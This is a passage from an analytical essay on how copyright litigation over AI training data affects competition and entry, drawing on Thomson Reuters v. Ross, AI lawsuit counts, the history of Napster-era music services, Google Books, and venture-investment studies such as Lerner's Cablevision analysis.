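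If Jing is right, legal exposure could even help small companies compete. Both companies in the example have the same legal duty, but in practice only the incumbent's costs go up, because the company with $5 billion faces an expected loss of $500 million and the company with $5 million faces no lawsuit.

However, this protection does not extend to companies that can afford to train a frontier model, which costs much more than $20 million, because any such company is worth suing. A company with $500 million is in the worst position, because it has enough money to attract a lawsuit but too little to survive losing. Jing responds well to the fear that copyright owners will pursue every tiny start-up, but her argument is weaker for a company that is raising the money to challenge OpenAI or Google.

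### Who gets sued

Jing supports her argument with the record of lawsuits. She finds that almost all of them target technology giants and well-funded AI companies. Her article reproduces a chart that appears to come from Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026), which covers only some of more than 100 lawsuits. A selection of notable cases will favour famous defendants, so the full list is a better test.

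*Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives a total of 128 suits as of 19 July 2026, including suits that have ended and those that courts have combined. Counting them by name gives 127, divided as follows.

| Main defendant | Suits |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Apple or Amazon | 70 |
| Other large companies, such as Adobe, Salesforce, Snap and ByteDance | 14 |
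| Younger AI companies, such as Perplexity, Suno, Stability AI and Runway | 30 |
| Smaller companies: Ross Intelligence, Lovo, Photobucket, Quizlet and SerpApi | 5 |
| Others, including shadow libraries, a university and investors' suits | 8 |

Two-thirds of the suits target large companies, and only 4% target small ones. Even 4% overstates the small companies' share, because it counts Quizlet, a study-tool company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2020. Some of the younger companies are also richer than they appear. When authors filed two suits over models from the start-up MosaicML, the data company Databricks had already bought it for $1.3 billion, and Databricks is a defendant.

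The 30 suits against younger AI companies fit Jing's rule, but they are less reassuring about competition because they target the sort of companies that might grow into serious competitors. Six are against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and five are against the music generator Suno. Suno's total had risen to nine by late November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. News publishers also sued Cohere, a Canadian company much smaller than OpenAI that develops language models for businesses. Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom* puts Cohere's valuation at nearly $7 billion and its recent fundraising at $500 million, and reports that a New York judge refused to dismiss the publishers' infringement claims.

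The count of lawsuits is also a weak test of Jing's theory because it does not measure how likely a small developer is to escape a claim. Nobody knows how many small companies train models on copyrighted works. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and may never copy a training set themselves. Owners may not know what an obscure company trained on, and the count leaves out any company that paid after receiving a threatening letter and was never sued.

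Smaller defendants have continued to appear since July. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that US newspapers have sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence is the clearest exception to Jing's rule. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded it after entering an IBM competition in 2014. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in ordinary English and receive relevant passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

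Ross had about ten million judicial opinions, but it needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train its search engine. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, had suitable material. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025).

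Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase, a legal services company. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, that the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, but Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

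In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross, a small company that had raised £6.6 million in a 2017 funding round, according to Legal Futures. That December the founders announced that they would close the service at the end of January. ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) blames the lawsuit, which it says left the company unable to raise another round of funding as its cash ran down. The founders had an obvious interest in blaming Thomson Reuters. Logue (2020), in *ROSS Intelligence Blames Thomson Reuters Lawsuit for Shutdown*, thought Ross's high valuation and rapid spending had also contributed. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that spends quickly depends on its next funding round, and few investors want to fund a lawsuit.

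Ross had insurance for its legal costs, so it kept litigating after it had no business left. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its antitrust claims against Thomson Reuters. In 2023 he also decided that a jury should hear the fair use defence. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports that he postponed the trial two days before its start date and asked for new arguments.

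Bibas changed his mind in February 2025. After comparing each of 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions, he held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. He rejected fair use mainly because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing product. Under the fourth factor, he found that Ross had meant to replace Westlaw. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, even though Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross that data. His reasoning partly supports Lemley and Noti-Victor's fear that courts will count lost licence fees as harm, although it did not depend on deals made by large AI developers.

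Ross opened its appeal brief by saying that it had used only 0.076% of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes and that Thomson Reuters had sued as the market began to recognise Ross's value (ROSS Intelligence, 2025). The appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026 and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw by using Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose.

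The ruling's importance for frontier developers is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rightsholders' view that the court's reasoning threatens frontier developers anyway. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright in wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A general-purpose chatbot is a less direct substitute for a novel than Ross was for Westlaw, so the decision probably matters most to developers of specialised products.

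### The value of removing a rival

The prospect of damages from Ross can hardly explain the lawsuit. Statutory damages would be between $1.7 million and $336 million if each of the 2,243 headnotes counts as a separate work, but at most $150,000 if they all count as parts of one compilation. Ross could never have paid the largest sum, and the smaller ones would not cover the cost of years of litigation.

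The suing rule therefore needs another term. Let *V* be what the owner gains if the defendant leaves the market, and *q* the probability that the lawsuit makes it leave. A competitor will sue when

*p* × min(*D*, *A*) + *q* × *V* > *c*.

In the earlier example, an owner expected to recover only $2.5 million from a start-up with $5 million, so a lawsuit costing $10 million was not worth bringing. If the lawsuit also has a 60% chance of closing the start-up, it is worth bringing as long as the closure is worth more than $12.5 million to the owner. That is a small sum for a company like Thomson Reuters, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue.

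The owner can gain *V* without winning. Ross left the market four years before Bibas rejected its fair use defence. A lawsuit that scares off investors can drive a rival out of the market even if the rival would eventually have won, so *q* can be larger than *p*.

Thomson Reuters may still have sued in good faith. Bibas held that Ross had not shown that the company misused its copyrights to stifle competition, and a company may sincerely want to protect its work from a competitor that copied it. Thomson Reuters also kept litigating for more than five years after Ross had closed, when it had no rival left to remove. It had other reasons to continue, including Ross's claims against it and the prospect of a ruling that would deter other companies from copying Westlaw. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 that nobody may use Westlaw's editorial content without the company's consent.

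That long case also counts against one of Jing's predictions. She expected any precedent about licensing markets to come from cases against large defendants, because suits against start-ups end in bankruptcy. But the first appellate ruling came in the case against Ross, which continued because insurance paid for the start-up's lawyers after it had run out of money.

The three major record companies sued Udio, whose software generates songs, in June 2024, when it had announced only $10 million in funding. Even if they could have taken all of it, an even chance of winning $10 million would not justify spending $10 million on a lawsuit. But machine-made songs compete with the record companies' own catalogues, and a lawsuit can force a music generator to accept their terms. Two of the three had settled with Udio by July 2026, and Universal's settlement included a licence for a new service. A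 copyright owner may therefore gain more from controlling a rival than from closing it.

Frontier developers sometimes sue small companies too. Google sued SerpApi, which sells automated access to search results. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v AI* (2024) describes the case as one about data scraping and breaking technical protections. Google has an ordinary interest in stopping companies from copying its search pages, but rival AI developers can use the scraped results to answer questions about current events. If Google wins, those rivals may lose a source of data that Google will still have.

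A copyright owner usually has less to gain from removing a general-purpose developer than a specialised one. If a newspaper drove Cohere out of business, readers could still ask ChatGPT or Gemini for the news. The newspaper would bear the whole cost of the lawsuit but share any benefit with every other publisher. Thomson Reuters had far fewer competitors in legal research, so removing one made more difference. The gain from removing a competitor therefore matters most in specialised markets such as law and music, and adds less to the risk for a developer trying to reach the frontier.

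### Investor fear

Jing concedes that a ruling in favour of licences could hurt start-ups without anyone suing them, because investors might refuse to fund a company with an unclear legal position. She expects the effect to be small because well-informed investors will realise that owners rarely sue poor companies, and because any precedent will come from cases against large ones.

Neither reason is very reassuring, because venture investors fund a poor company in the hope that it will become rich, and by then it will be worth suing. Suppose a start-up has a one in ten chance of being worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value is $500 million. If success would also bring a lawsuit with an even chance of costing $1 billion, the expected value falls to $450 million. If the lawsuit had the same chance of costing $4 billion, the expected value would fall to $300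 million. The investors lose 10% of the expected value in the first case and 40% in the second, even though nobody sues the company while it is small.

The delay does help, because a successful company has revenue to pay with and owners generally have only three years to sue after a claim arises. However, a company that copies the same works again for its next model may give the owners a new claim. Jing's point about precedent does not help, because a ruling against OpenAI would make a smaller company's investors more worried about its chances in court.

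If its founders' account is accurate, Ross is direct evidence that a lawsuit can frighten investors, but Thomson Reuters had already sued the company. The possibility of a future lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent, and the large sums that investors have put into AI companies since 2023 suggest that it has not frightened most of them away. However, we cannot tell from those sums which start-ups failed to get funding.

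### Cheaper enforcement

Jing also concedes that her argument depends on lawsuits remaining expensive. If copyright owners form collective bodies that grant standard licences and bring standard claims, suing each company will cost less. If a lawsuit cost $100,000 instead of $10 million, with the same even odds, it would be worth suing any company with more than $200,000, including the start-up with $5 million.

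Copyright owners do sometimes sue defendants with little money. ASCAP, a US society that collects royalties for songwriters, regularly sues bars and restaurants that play music without a licence. Few of them have much money, but the cases are simple and most end in a settlement. A claim about AI training is harder to prove because the owner has to find out what the developer copied. Demanding standard fees from AI developers will become practical only if the law makes them disclose their training data or courts settle the main legal questions.

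Some plaintiffs already reuse their work. The July map shows that Ted Entertainment, which makes YouTube videos, has sued seven companies, and a plaintiff named Beaulier has sued four. Later complaints presumably cost less to write than the first. So far these plaintiffs have used the savings to sue more large companies. All 11 of their suits name established businesses such as Apple, Snap and Roblox.

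If enforcement became cheaper, licences probably would too. A bar can license music by paying ASCAP an annual fee, and a start-up could license training data in a similar way if a collective body offered millions of works under one licence, at a price that rose with revenue. The start-up would no longer be too poor to be worth suing, but it would also no longer need to negotiate with thousands of owners. Whether small developers were better off would depend largely on the minimum fee.

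### The copyright owners' competition argument

Copyright owners make their own competition argument, that free copying subsidises some of the richest companies in the world and that having to pay would restrain them. The New York Times alleged in its 2023 complaint that OpenAI and Microsoft were free-riding on its investment in journalism, and that products trained on its articles had helped raise Microsoft's market value by a trillion dollars in a year. The Authors Guild argued in its complaint that year that OpenAI could have trained on out-of-copyright works or paid a reasonable fee for the rest. Hendrix notes that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, has since filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

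The argument is strong as a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that free training data increases concentration among developers. Small companies can use free data too, and in the free-entry model a lower fixed cost means more firms. Making everyone pay would take money from Microsoft's smaller rivals as well as from Microsoft. Copyright owners need some reason to think that free copying helps the largest companies more.

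Google's search engine may give it an advantage over start-ups in getting publishers' articles. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google under antitrust law in 2025. It alleges that publishers have to let Google use their articles for AI-written answers if they want to appear properly in its search results, which bring them many of their readers. By contrast, a publisher can block a start-up's crawler and lose almost nothing. If Penske is right, Google gets free use of articles that a start-up may have to pay for, and making Google pay would reduce its advantage.

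A general duty to pay for training data would also help developers that already do so, though it would not necessarily increase their number. Bria, for example, trains image generators on licensed pictures and competes with companies that copied pictures from the web without paying.

Jing's rule gives the owners some further support. If they sue mainly the companies that can pay, liability works a little like a tax on large developers, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest payment so far. But such a tax restrains the largest company only if smaller ones escape it, and Cohere and Suno have both been sued. A $1 billion damages award would also be a much smaller share of Google's wealth than of theirs.

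The FTC was more cautious in its October 2023 comment to the US Copyright Office. It warned that training on creators' work without their consent might be an unfair method of competition, which supports the owners. It also warned that large technology companies could use their wealth to indemnify customers or buy exclusive licences for training data, and that this might entrench their power. Jing ends her reply with a similar view. She considers exclusive licences a more lasting threat to competition than precedent, because a start-up that owners never bother to sue still cannot train on data that a rival has bought the sole right to use.

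## File sharing, online music and book scanning, 1999 to 2015

Online music start-ups faced lawsuits and refusals to license at the same time, often from the same few copyright owners. Both sides of the AI dispute draw on their history. That history is over, so we know which companies closed, which survived and who ended up with the customers.

### Betamax and Napster

The legal background was a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, arguing that it was responsible when people taped films at home. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four. Under the Betamax rule, a company may sell copying equipment without being liable for its customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful use. The majority thought that recording a programme to watch it later was such a use.

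The Chicago law professor Picker explains in *Copyright and Innovation* that a rule like this lets an entrant spend its resources on meeting a legal standard instead of negotiating for permission. The rule helped Sony's competitors as much as Sony. VHS recorders, developed by Sony's rival JVC, drove Betamax out of most homes within a few years of the ruling. Carrier and Slater point out that the studios prospered too, because home video came to earn more than the box office.

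Napster hoped for the same protection. Shawn Fanning, recently out of high school, launched it in June 1999 with $50,000 that his partner raised. The software let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's machines, but a central database listed who had which song. *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (Menell, 2025) recounts that tens of millions of people downloaded the program, although the company had no way of making money from them.

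The record labels sued Napster in December 1999. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of San Francisco ordered the company to stop the infringement in July 2000, and a federal appeals court largely agreed with her the following February. The Betamax rule did not protect Napster, because the company ran a continuing service, knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked them. Sony, by contrast, had no control over its recorders after selling them. Napster could not meet the terms of the final order, so it shut down in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy a year later.

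### MP3.com

MP3.com is a closer precedent for AI training than Napster because the company itself copied the music. In January 2000 it launched a service that let people listen online to CDs they owned. A customer put a disc in their computer to prove ownership, and MP3.com played the album from its own copy. To build the service, it had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them without permission.

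Judge Jed Rakoff of New York rejected MP3.com's fair use defence within months, finding that the company had merely delivered the same recordings through a new medium. In September 2000 he set statutory damages at $25,000 a CD. Universal thought it owned as many as 10,000 of the CDs and MP3.com counted 4,700, so the total would have been $250 million by Universal's estimate or about $118 million by MP3.com's. Rakoff treated each CD as one work. Counting each song separately at the same rate would have made the damages perhaps ten times as large.

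MP3.com had already settled with the other major labels, and it paid Universal $53.4 million that November. Universal's parent, Vivendi, bought the company the next year for about $372 million. MP3.com's shareholders recovered some money, but an independent company became a subsidiary of one of the largest copyright owners.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup approved of Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. This only superficially resembles what MP3.com did, because Anthropic kept its scans in-house, while MP3.com played its copies to the public.

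### Suing the backers

Napster had little money, so the labels pursued the companies that had financed it. The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad had led a $15 million investment in May 2000 and installed one of its partners as chief executive. Bertelsmann, a German media group that owned the record label BMG, had lent Napster roughly $90 million, hoping to turn it into a licensed subscription service.

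Universal and EMI sued both backers in 2003, alleging that they had controlled Napster and kept the infringement going. Judge Patel refused to dismiss the claims. Bertelsmann eventually paid $60 million to Universal, $110 million to Warner and $130 million to a group of music publishers. Those three settlements alone totaled more than three times what it had lent Napster.

These lawsuits weaken Jing's argument that having few assets protects a start-up from being sued. In the rule for when a lawsuit pays, *A* stood for the defendant's assets. If the copyright owner can also reach an investor, *A* includes the investor's assets, and a start-up with $5 million and a backer with $500 million becomes worth suing. This theory of investor liability has limits, because shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. Hummer Winblad was exposed because one of its partners ran Napster, and an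 investor that merely buys shares faces much less risk. But venture capital firms often take board seats, and a large company that finances a frontier developer may also supply its computers and sell its models.

### Grokster and its successors

After Patel's order, programmers quickly wrote file-sharing software that served the same users without a central directory, according to Seltzer's *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*. The best known were Grokster, Kazaa and StreamCast's Morpheus, which made money from advertising. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published advice telling developers how to avoid Napster's fate by learning as little as possible about what users were copying, dividing the system's functions among separate companies and offering no customer support.

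Menell calls this advice cynical and argues that it made the systems less efficient and less private. He filed a brief supporting the film studios against Grokster, while Lemley, one of the two professors behind the theory of anticompetitive acquiescence, was Grokster's lawyer. Whichever side was right, liability changed how the products were designed. Companies gave up features that users would have liked because those features might be used as evidence against them.

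Two lower courts held that the Betamax rule protected the file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast. When the film studios and record labels appealed, the companies argued that liability would threaten investment and give copyright owners a veto over new technology (Mondaq, 2005). The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the companies in June 2005.

Justice David Souter set out an inducement rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005). A company that distributes a product to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The copyright owner has to prove that purpose through the company's clear statements or other active steps. Grokster and StreamCast had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out protected songs, and earned more from advertising as people used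 their software more.

The justices left the Betamax rule in place but disagreed about its breadth. As Goldman explains in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the companies should lose under that rule as well. Justice Breyer and two others disagreed. Under the inducement rule, a company that promotes only lawful uses should win. But the evidence of its intentions is in emails and business plans, which copyright owners can usually get only by suing, so even a cautious entrant may have to pay for much of a lawsuit before a judge can clear it.

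Most of the companies that enabled free copying did not survive.

| Company | Result of the lawsuits | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | Lost in 2001 | Bankrupt in 2002; the software company Roxio bought the name |
| MP3.com | Lost in 2000, then settled | Vivendi Universal bought it in 2001 |
| Aimster | Lost in 2002 and on appeal in 2003 | Closed |
| iMesh | Settled for about $4 million in 2004 | Became a licensed service |
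| Grokster | Lost in 2005 and accepted a $50 million judgment | Closed in 2005 |
| StreamCast | Lost in 2006 | Bankrupt in 2008 |
| Kazaa | Settled for over $100 million in 2006 | Became a small licensed service, then closed |
| LimeWire | Lost in 2010 and settled for $105 million in 2011 | Stopped file sharing in 2010 |

The lawsuits were much better at removing file-sharing companies than at stopping free copying, which continued after the companies were gone. Many users moved to BitTorrent, which needs no central company to operate it. Meta later used the same system to download books.

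### The labels' own services

In 2001 five major labels dominated recorded music. The labels that consumers later sued accounted for over 80% of CDs and digital music sold, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Starr et al v Sony BMG Music Entertainment et al* (2010). The five majors responded to Napster with two subscription services. According to Stereophile's *Industry Roundup*, Warner, EMI and BMG owned MusicNet with the software company RealNetworks, while Sony and Universal owned Pressplay.

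Both services were poor products. A customer who wanted music from all the big labels had to subscribe to both, for a total of $240 a year, according to the complaint that Cherry and Pearson (2010) summarise. The services also tightly limited moving songs to a CD or portable player.

The US Department of Justice opened an antitrust inquiry in 2001. By late October, its investigators had sent at least ten formal demands for information about whether the labels were colluding to keep start-ups out of online music, according to Stereophile's *Justice Department vs. Big Music*. The Department closed the inquiry in December 2003, announcing in its *Statement by Assistant Attorney General R. Hewitt Pate* (2003) that the labels' ventures had not harmed consumers or reduced competition. Pate pointed to the growing variety of authorised outlets.

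Techdirt's *DOJ Doesn't See Any Antitrust Violations In Failed Online Music Stores* (2003) gave a less flattering explanation, that the labels' services had flopped and nearly everyone seemed by then to be signing deals to open download stores. This is compatible with the Department's finding. If the labels did hope to control online music, they had failed by the time the inquiry ended. Because the market had already opened, the finding is little evidence about the position of companies that could not get licences in 2001. Consumers sued the labels over the same ventures, and a federal appeals court revived their case in 2010.

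In 2003 Roxio bought Pressplay, a music service that two major labels had built, and reopened it under the name of Napster, which had been the most famous unlicensed music service.

### Apple and Spotify

Apple opened its music store in April 2003 with 200,000 songs at 99 cents each and sold a million in the first week. Apple was an outsider to the music business, and the labels risked little because the store at first worked only on Macs, which few people owned. Apple did not need to earn much from songs because it made its money on the iPod.

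The labels had tried to run the online music market themselves, but by 2010 Apple accounted for roughly 70% of US download sales. That share alone adds 4,900 points to the Herfindahl index, far above the level at which US agencies now treat a market as highly concentrated.

Legal liability was only one cause of the market's concentration. People also liked the iPod. The labels had insisted on copy protection, and Apple's version worked only with Apple's players, so customers who had bought hundreds of songs would lose the use of them if they switched. The labels later sold songs without copy protection, partly to help Amazon compete. The terms of the licences probably did more to concentrate this market than the need for a licence did.

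Apple also benefited from a lawsuit the labels had lost. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to block the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. Carrier (2013) argues in *Copyright and Innovation* that a win for the labels would have blocked the iPod as well.

Spotify shows that a start-up can enter a market in which everyone needs a licence. Founded in Sweden in 2006, it negotiated with the labels before launching in Europe in 2008 and did not open in the United States until July 2011. The licences were expensive. The major labels and Merlin, an agency for independent labels, together took roughly 17% of the company, and copyright owners came to receive about 70% of its revenue. Paying in shares suits a company with little cash and gives the labels a reason to want the service to succeed, though perhaps also a reason to be less generous to its next competitor.

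Pandora, an internet radio service launched in 2005, did not need record labels' consent to play their recordings. A statutory licence let it play them at officially set rates, as long as listeners could not choose particular songs on demand. *Copyright's Law of Dissemination* (Noti-Victor, 2023) describes US copyright law as full of such departures from ordinary bargaining. They do not always make entry cheap. *The Seesaw Effect* (Lichtman, 2024) explains that a streaming service needs several permissions to play even one song, and that federal law regulates the price of only some of them. If the regulated price falls, the owner of an unregulated right can ask for more.

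### Carrier's interviews

Most companies that never got a licence left little evidence behind. Carrier tried to recover their history in *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story* (2012) by interviewing 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, venture capital firms and the recording industry about what happened after the Napster ruling. In the abstract, which Barnold Law (2012) reprints, he concludes that the ruling reduced innovation and left a venture capital "wasteland" in digital music.

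The interviewees described companies that had tried to obey the law. One company could block nearly all the files the labels named, but the labels demanded that none of their music appear. Another offered the labels a blank cheque but still closed because, its representative said, they "just wanted us dead". Others recalled threats to sue founders personally, in cases that would cost $15 million to $20 million to defend. One interviewee called statutory damages "effectively infinite", and another described the suits against the Hummer Winblad partners as a warning to other investors.

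Companies that obtained licences were still at risk. Interviewees complained of advance payments so large that they ruined companies, and of labels that raised their demands as soon as a service became profitable. Music had only a few important licensors, and each could close a service by refusing to renew. Carrier and Slater fear concentration in AI for a different reason, which is that a small company could not arrange all the licences it would need.

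Carrier quoted his interviewees anonymously, and the general counsel of the record labels' trade association objected that readers could not check the quotations or their context. Carrier replied in 2013 that he had sent each interviewee every quotation he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small changes, and the law review checked the other three interviewees' quotations against recordings. The interviewees included Hilary Rosen, who had led the labels' association during the Napster case, so they were not all disappointed entrepreneurs.

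Carrier's checks mean that he probably reported his interviewees accurately, but their accounts may still be wrong. They were recalling events from about a decade earlier, and the Mass Law Blog cautioned that some may have had personal motives for what they said. The entrepreneurs, like Ross Intelligence's founders, had reason to blame lawsuits for their companies' failures. Carrier also did not choose his sample at random, so we cannot tell how typical these companies were.

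A bigger problem is that the dot-com crash happened at the same time as the Napster ruling, which Carrier called an ideal setting for a natural experiment. US venture capital investment in all industries fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2003, so money for digital music would have shrunk even if Napster had won. Separating the effect of the ruling from that of the crash requires a comparison group. Carrier didn't have one, but a later study of the Cablevision ruling on remote video recorders did. Carrier's interviews are good evidence of how lawsuits frightened founders and investors, but not of how much investment the lawsuits prevented.

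### Did the lawsuits help a paying market grow?

Marks, who was general counsel of the labels' trade association, argues in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that lawsuits removed services that paid creators nothing and let licensed ones replace them. By 2013 there were more than 500 licensed services, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. US digital revenue rose from under $200 million to over $4 billion in nine years.

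A market with 500 services can still be highly concentrated, and Apple alone had most US download sales. The digital market also grew quickly while the industry as a whole shrank by about half. Marks puts digital revenue at almost 60% of the industry's total, which implies a total of about $7 billion in 2012, down from $14.6 billion in 1999.

Marks's evidence on investment is weaker. He reports that venture investment in media and entertainment grew by more than 50% after *Grokster*, but that is the growth in the sector's share of all venture capital, which rose from 4.6% to 7.1%. In dollars, investment rose by about 40% between 2004 and 2012, according to figures he cites. Carrier replies that the sector includes televisions, sports facilities and games, so its growth reveals little about music start-ups. He adds that the $1 billion invested in music companies in 2011 and 2012 does not disprove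 a lost decade before that.

Carrier's interviewees thought that if Napster had won, the labels would have had to accept a licensing deal with an upfront payment and a monthly fee for each user. Marks asks why a company that had just won the right to pay nothing would agree to pay. Menell adds that if Napster had charged its users, they would have left for free copycats, which the labels could not have stopped without a clear ruling on liability.

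Menell's argument about copycats is sound, but Apple's experience limits how far it applies. Apple's music store opened three days after a federal judge ruled in favour of Grokster and StreamCast, and people bought songs from it even though Kazaa was free and very popular. A good enough paid service could evidently succeed without every free one disappearing.

Legal pressure may also have helped Apple indirectly, by making the free services worse. Menell describes file-sharing software full of pop-up advertisements and unwanted programs, some of which people could not remove without disabling the file sharing. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit has little reason to build a reputation, and respectable investors and advertisers will avoid it. For many people, 99 cents was a reasonable price for a clean, correctly labeled file.

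### Google Books

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners. It let people search the full text and showed short extracts from books still in copyright. The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in 2005, and in 2008 the parties proposed a $125 million settlement that went far beyond the original dispute.

Under the settlement, Google could have sold access to millions of out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Many of those owners were unknown or impossible to find, so competitors could not have bought licences from them. Google would have gained the rights anyway, because a class action settlement can bind absent members of the class. To obtain the same rights, a rival would have had to copy millions of books, wait for someone to sue it on behalf of all the owners and negotiate a similar settlement.

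Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, partly because it would have given Google an advantage over competitors and control over unclaimed books. Google then won on fair use in 2013 and again on appeal in 2015. Lemley and Noti-Victor treat the rejection as a model for judges who review AI settlements, because Chin considered competitors and the public as well as the parties. The fair use ruling was better for entrants than the settlement would have been, since any company could rely on it to build a similar search tool.

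Few companies followed Google into book scanning after the courts ruled in its favour. Microsoft had closed its own project in 2008 after digitising 750,000 books, and no commercial rival has matched Google's collection. The ruling removed a legal obstacle, but it came a decade after Google had started, and rivals would still have had to pay for their own scanning. Free access to training data could likewise do little for AI competition if other costs or a long head start keep entrants away.

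Whether a settlement dangerously favours the company that signs it depends on what it permits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement in *Bartz* released only past claims, so it gave the company no special right to train on those books in future. A class settlement that licensed future training on works whose owners nobody can find would again raise Judge Chin's concern about the Google Books settlement.

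### How far the history applies to AI

Most of the music cases concerned liability for other people's copying. Napster and Grokster ran services or distributed software, and their users made the copies. AI developers make training copies themselves, so neither the Betamax rule nor the inducement rule decides whether training is lawful. Those rules matter more when a user gets a chatbot to reproduce a protected work. MP3.com and Google are better precedents for training because both companies made the copies themselves. MP3.com lost after supplying users with the recordings, and Google won after using its scans to help people find books.

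Copyright ownership was also far more concentrated in music. A music service without Universal's catalogue had a serious gap, so a handful of labels could decide who entered the market. No newspaper or book publisher has that power over a general-purpose language model, which can learn English from other sources. Developers of music generators are much closer to Napster's position, and the same labels have now licensed some of them.

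In the music cases, copyright owners sued many small companies. Napster had no revenue, but it gave away everything the labels sold, so closing it was worth far more to them than any amount it could pay. As in the Ross case, the owners stood to gain from removing a competitor. That motive is weaker when the defendant develops general-purpose AI.

The companies that won the music market were mostly outsiders to it. The incumbents were the labels, which owned the copyrights, so the outsiders' success is poor evidence against the fear that liability protects incumbents. Apple and later Google and Amazon were new to selling music but already large in other businesses, and they could accept thin margins because music helped them sell something else. Spotify is the main exception. If AI followed the same course, companies new to the field could still reach the frontier under a licensing requirement,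 but most would probably be rich companies from other industries or start-ups willing to give copyright owners a share of the business.

AI developers have also had much more time than the online music services did. Judge Patel ordered Napster to stop about 14 months after its launch, and MP3.com faced a ruinous damages award within eight months of starting its service. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and still had no ruling on fair use from Judge Stein four years later. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on song lyrics while the music publishers' case continued. The leading developers have used those years to build businesses that can pay for licences, settlements and lawyers. An entrant that starts after an adverse ruling would lack that time to grow, and in that respect would be closer to Napster than to OpenAI.

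## Measured effects of legal exposure on investment and entry

Carrier's interviews could not separate the effect of the Napster ruling from that of the dot-com crash. Economists usually handle this problem with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in investment where the law stayed the same from the change over the same period where the law changed. The effect of a crash that hits both places equally then cancels out. Researchers have used this method, or a similar one, to study copyright risk, data protection law and patent suits.

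### The Cablevision ruling

In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued and won in March 2007, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the ruling in August 2008. The reversal mattered to any company that stored customers' files, because a studio or record label could have made similar claims over films and songs those customers had bought. Venture investors had feared such lawsuits, particularly after the labels sued Napster's backers.

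*The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (Lerner, 2011) compared investment in US cloud computing companies with investment in the European Union, where the ruling had no force. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) extended the work with data on 243 companies, and its main comparison covered 2006 to 2010.

| Quarterly average | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
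|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud investment | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| EU cloud investment | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |
| Cloud share of US venture investment in IT | 3.2% | 6.3% | +3.2 points |
| Cloud share of EU venture investment in IT | 1.2% | 1.8% | +0.6 points |

The cloud companies' share rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. Lerner and Rafert estimate that this difference was worth about $728 million over two and a half years, or up to $1.3 billion in other versions of their calculation.

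The dollar estimates are uncertain. US cloud companies raised about $1.85 billion in the ten quarters after the ruling, only $540 million more than they would have raised at the earlier rate. Even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect exceeds that increase, which implies that cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling. This is possible, because the financial crisis cut venture investment in other technology companies. But if US cloud investment would otherwise have grown by 27%, as it did in Europe, the ruling added only about $180 million. The European figure is also uncertain, because $7 million a quarter is roughly the size of one early funding round.

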